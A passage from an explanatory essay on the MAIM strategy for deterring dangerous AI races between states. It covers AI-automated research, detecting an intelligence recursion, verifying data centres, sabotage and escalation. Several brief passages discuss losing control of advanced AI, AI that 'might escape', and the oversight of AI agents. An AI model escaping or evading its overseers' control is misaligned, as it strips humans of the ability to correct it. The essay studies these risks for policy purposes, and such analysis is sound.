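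AI companies have now published figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

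This falls short of an intelligence recursion, but it looks like the gradual progress Abecassis had in mind. The success rate doubled in seven months, and a foreign observer would have struggled to name a date when anything changed.

Outside evaluators have found AI progress hard to judge even with access to a company's confidential evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, another leading developer. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a mild version of Arnold's problem with spying, because the best evidence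 of how dangerous a project is may also be what its owner most wants to keep from competitors.

The evidence on speed is more favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In one simple model they cite, superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI can keep improving itself through software alone. That is within the "months to years" that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

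Lifland and colleagues' forecast also shows how quickly experts' estimates can change. They infer from METR's findings that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. Intelligence agencies could make similar mistakes. They would also have less than the full year, because they must first notice the recursion and persuade their leaders to act, and each warning on the escalation ladder takes time.

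The strongest new evidence for Arnold's argument supports his point that proxies can mislead. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, had required companies to report a model to the government if its training reached that size. An intelligence agency that watched only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of those Claude models.

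Hendrycks and colleagues had called computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. A correlation that holds across many years of ever larger models can still be a poor guide to who is ahead this year. Kaplan himself considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A recursion would need a lot of it to run its AI researchers and their experiments, so large data centres should remain worth watching. States can learn from them which companies are capable of a recursion, but not whether one has begun.

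Anthropic's charts also revealed three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. The last was well ahead of its best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The public learned of these models because Anthropic chose to publish the charts, but foreign intelligence services may have known sooner. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model weights. If so, at least one side could see the other's work very well.

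### Checking what a data centre is doing

Verification would give states better evidence than stolen documents and satellite photographs. The simplest method, which developers have already demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips, checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a landmark. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the landmark. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

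Hendrycks and colleagues propose using tamper-evident cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, alongside inspectors' visits to confirm that declared chips stay on site. Chips could also require regular cryptographic permission to keep working, connect only to an approved list of other chips, or block unauthorised model training.

These measures work well against smuggling and secret data centres. They are less help against a recursion at a declared site, where AIs would do the research needed to build better AIs. Ten thousand AIs doing research would mostly be trained models answering prompts, as in a chatbot service, so a chip that could only distinguish training from inference might not detect them.

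Dean and Larsen propose a more direct check in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a plan for slowing AI development by agreement. Companies would log every job their chips run, with its purpose, user and model. In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66 per cent of its computing power on making AI more capable, while one that is slowing down spends 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that is a share of all computing power, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 of them.

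Anthropic has proposed publishing similar information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how a company divides its computing power, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how much of its AI research is done by AI. The last measure is close to what a rival watching for a recursion would want to know. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations, though a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe the results.

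Hendrycks and colleagues hope for AI inspectors that would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the work complied with an agreement. In 2025, they called the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Because the inspectors would not share their evidence, each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them and that the operators had shown them everything.

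US and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI, at least in general terms, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These talks produced no arrangement for inspecting data centres, and the November agreement was a statement of principle that gave neither side a way to check whether the other was keeping to it.

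### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis proposes moving the red line to something states can observe more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Few companies can make such chips, and a large data centre takes time to build, so a state could spot a violation well before anyone used the chips to train a dangerous model. It would not have to judge what an AI laboratory's agents were doing at the time.

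The line would also stop harmless work, because the same chips run medical research and consumer services. MIRI's essay acknowledges that the policy would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Abecassis wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter only its most dangerous forms. His line would also conflict with their advice to build more chip factories at home.

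Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects will stay stable only while those projects are highly visible and easy to attack. This could change if frontier training no longer needs many thousands of chips. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to halt frontier work until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

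Governments would also have to keep lowering an earlier red line. As algorithms improve, a given number of chips can produce a more capable model, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high the next. Governments would then have to decide what to do about the chips that companies already own.

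## Whether the threat of sabotage would prevent a race or start a war

A state that detects a dangerous project in time still has to stop it, and the project's owner has to expect that the state will. The last four conditions on MIRI's checklist concern this threat: whether the attacker can carry it out, whether it is willing to, whether the threatened harm outweighs the racer's possible gain, and whether the racer responds to the prospect of harm at all. David Abecassis, who drew up the list, has the strongest doubts about the first and third of these.

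### Stopping a project or slowing it down

Because developers track a model's performance closely during training, Abecassis expects them to notice tampering before the run ends and restart from a version saved before the damage. He doubts that attacks on hardware would work much better. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips may come from several manufacturers and belong to different operators, who could cut the power before an attack spread. Hitting enough targets with missiles would also be hard. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

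These points apply more to a whole national AI industry than to a single project. A rival who wanted to stop one intelligence recursion might need to hit only a few sites, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that such a project needs enormous data centres. An open attack could also do more damage than a covert weapon like Stuxnet.

Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI race. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players believe about sabotage.

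Delay might be enough to prevent a strategic monopoly, which is one of MAIM's purposes. A monopoly requires a lead, and sabotage that delays the leader by six months wipes out a six-month lead. Delay does less to prevent a loss of control, because in the games Abecassis describes, both projects continue towards the point at which their owners might lose control of them.

### Whether giving in costs less than being attacked

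Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic difficulty in a RAND commentary in March 2025. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their statement that halting would bring "essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged. Such a state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Some invented payoffs show how much a state's decision to race depends on the value it places on stopping. Suppose it values superintelligence at 100 and a failed project at −10. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 100 − 110*s*. The state stops only if stopping is worth more than that. The attacker could also punish the state after sabotaging its project, for instance by damaging assets unrelated to AI, which might lower the value of failure to −100. The table gives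 the success rate sabotage would have to exceed in each case.

| Value of stopping | Sabotage alone | Sabotage and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **0** (the rival stops too) | 91% | 50% |
| **−10** (the same as a failed project) | No rate is enough | 55% |
| **−50** (the rival continues) | No rate is enough | 75% |

The middle row shows the RAND argument that if stopping is as bad for a state as failing, even certain sabotage leaves it indifferent between stopping and continuing. If the rival stops too, the threat can work, but the sabotage has to be very reliable. Repeated attacks could help, since four independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, would have about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the victim would learn from each attempt, and a single success might only cause a delay.

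The bottom row shows the situation that advocates of racing fear most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent the advocates' view with a payoff of 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They reject this as a reason to race, partly because a state can influence whether its opponent races. Under MAIM, it would do so by threatening to sabotage the opponent's project. Both sides' restraint therefore depends on whether sabotage is reliable enough to make racing unattractive and to protect a state that holds back.

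Adding punishment to the threat of sabotage would make it stronger in theory, but also more dangerous. Abecassis notes that scholars often consider deterrence by denial more stable than deterrence by punishment, and he fears that MAIM would need punishment to work. Other states might also be unable to punish a state that had completed a superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these tests are too strict, because MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. If rivals reserve their most severe sabotage for an intelligence recursion, that state has a reason to choose less risky methods.

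This answers the RAND argument fairly well, because a state gives up less by changing methods than by abandoning the programme. If a slower, permitted programme were worth 20 in the example, sabotage that succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time would deter a recursion on its own. The state must still be able to tell which methods its rivals will tolerate, and the rivals must be able to see which methods it is using.

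The last condition on the checklist is more favourable to MAIM. Leaders often avoid large risks, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop them even if racing had the higher average payoff. But Abecassis thinks fear or ambition could make them unusually reckless. A government might also let private companies continue because it worries that any interference would make it lose the race.

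### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

The figure of 100 depends on the assumption that superintelligence is worth almost any risk. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why the first state to build it might not dominate the others. First, AI capabilities may not jump suddenly, and when they wrote in April 2025 China was only about six months behind. Second, China could probably steal the model. Third, nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to be able to retaliate.

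Hendrycks and Khoja accept that countries' AI capabilities may be only months apart now, but argue that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. This answers the first reason but is a weaker answer to the third, because even a country with a very large lead in AI would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that superintelligence would not end nuclear deterrence, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, without a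 rehearsal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop an enemy from smuggling small nuclear devices into the country beforehand.

Fearon also doubts that economic growth would make up for this. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concedes that an AI able to control foreign leaders' minds would be different. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show how a superintelligence would overcome the obstacles Fearon describes.

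A smaller prize would make racing easier to deter and give rivals less reason to risk an attack. If superintelligence were worth 10 instead of 100, and stopping were worth 0, sabotage that worked more than half the time would be enough to deter racing. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than what it can actually do. A government might attack to prevent a first strike that its rival could not carry out.

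### Retaliation and the pressure to strike first

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They think AI lacks four of them and are unsure about the other three.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | No: progress is gradual |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No: a project's danger may be hidden |
| The victim knows who attacked | No: an AI-run attack may be untraceable |
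| The ability to retaliate survives | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear: developers can rebuild data centres or move training |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of the weapons | Unclear: advanced AI might escape |
| Both sides understand the situation | No: states do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preventive attack, which addresses the rows about attribution and surviving retaliation. They also point out that MAD survived even though events strained its assumptions. The row about losing control arguably supports them, because a dangerous AI may threaten other states even if its owner never means to use it against them, whereas a warhead can sit safely in a silo for decades.

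A more serious problem for MAIM is that the project's owner could threaten to retaliate against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such threats deter foreign hackers from attacking the power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they may also deter them from attacking an American AI project's data centres.

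Mild, deniable sabotage would carry less risk. Mueller thinks some attacks would certainly fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, though nobody can be sure where that threshold is. He adds that attacks small enough to conceal may have more limited effects. If so, a rival would have to accept a greater risk of retaliation for its sabotage to have a chance of working.

Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI projects in return may not protect a project either. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to cripple the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would need to threaten something worse, and a small attack could then grow into a larger conflict.

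The RAND commentary warned, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when the critical moment had arrived. If one side waited too long to attack, the other might complete a superintelligence capable of blocking the attack. Striking early on doubtful evidence could therefore seem safer than waiting for proof.

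Hendrycks and Khoja answer, as they did to Arnold, that the danger comes from the race itself. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They argue that MAIM makes such a war less likely by giving states an agreed order of escalation and ways to inspect one another.

If governments were already inclined to attack, clearer rules and milder forms of sabotage could prevent a larger conflict. But preparing attacks and leaving data centres exposed might also lead governments to consider attacking when they otherwise would not have.

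### How likely a preventive attack is

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low. They examine three scenarios and find war more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly than if a rival wants to prevent a monopoly. The leader would therefore be the more likely attacker, whereas in MAIM the state that is behind attacks the leader.

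Import AI, a newsletter, quotes a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper as finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. These beliefs are close to the first premise of *Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM depends on governments taking the stakes seriously, but that could also make them readier to attack. Mueller advises a state that leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival is insecure.

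Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it.

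Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands could have attack plans ready before their leaders believed in superintelligence, because they routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. This is a good reason to expect espionage and perhaps minor sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that a president would approve an attack that might start a war.

Much depends on how Beijing sees AI, and the evidence about its views is thin. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They expect gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies pioneer the technology and then using it more effectively. It would then have reason to steal American research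 but little reason to destroy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese military researchers don't separate companies from the state so neatly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a study of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's capabilities to American state power, so they might see a breakthrough at a private laboratory as a threat from the American government. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones, but cite no Chinese sources for this.

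### Restraint, resilience and hardening

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Under his strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, avoid falling far behind, and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. The strategy includes hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI facilities, measures that Hendrycks and colleagues consider dangerous.

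Both sides of the debate draw lessons from the Cold War. Mazarr thinks peace depended on each superpower's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. By the same reasoning, hardening data centres calms a crisis, because nobody gains by attacking early if the attack cannot achieve much. He argues that MAIM reverses this reasoning by making first strikes part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare hardening to missile defence, which could let its owner escape the vulnerability that keeps the peace and so tempt rivals to attack early.

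These views rest on different expectations about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, and years of work to turn them into practical advantages. In that case a hardened laboratory would give its owner no sudden monopoly, and rivals could tolerate it. They would have much more to fear if an intelligence recursion produced a decisive lead within months. The AI Futures Project's model, in which AI improves itself to superintelligence in about a year, supports Hendrycks and colleagues on the speed of research, but it doesn't settle how quickly a state could build and deploy new weapons.

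Mueller warns that a state cannot maximise both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He sees an advantage in protection, because most defensive measures add little offensive power. But these measures can be expensive, and an attacker may target a part of the industry that is still exposed. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange, because American AI development is spread over several private companies with many duplicate facilities.

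*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another version of resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. That makes it easier to adopt than a treaty but leaves a rival free to start a dangerous recursion. If the rival then lost control of its AI, hardened American data centres would be little protection.

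Patell and Guest want to reduce the fear that might lead to an attack by having the United States commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it became able to. Such a promise is hard to believe, because the rewards for breaking it could far outweigh any damage to America's reputation, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI in this way. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour.

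They admit that reassurance would probably fail if an adversary was sure that America would gain decisive power and wanted to use it for conquest. An uncertain adversary might need much less reassurance. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it first if so, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then use it against China. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. Reducing only the last figure to 20 per cent would lower the combined risk to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make war seem the worse choice. Partial trust may therefore be enough, which is a useful correction to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. But even a completely trustworthy promise not to attack would not reassure a state that feared America might lose control of its AI.

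Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational alternative, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination over red lines and escalation. It would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, so hardening would alarm a rival much more than in Mazarr's strategy, where it accompanies a promise not to attack and efforts to reassure the other side. A rival would have all the reasons to strike early that Hendrycks and colleagues describe if it saw a hardened site, could not tell what was happening inside and knew that the United States still hoped to win.
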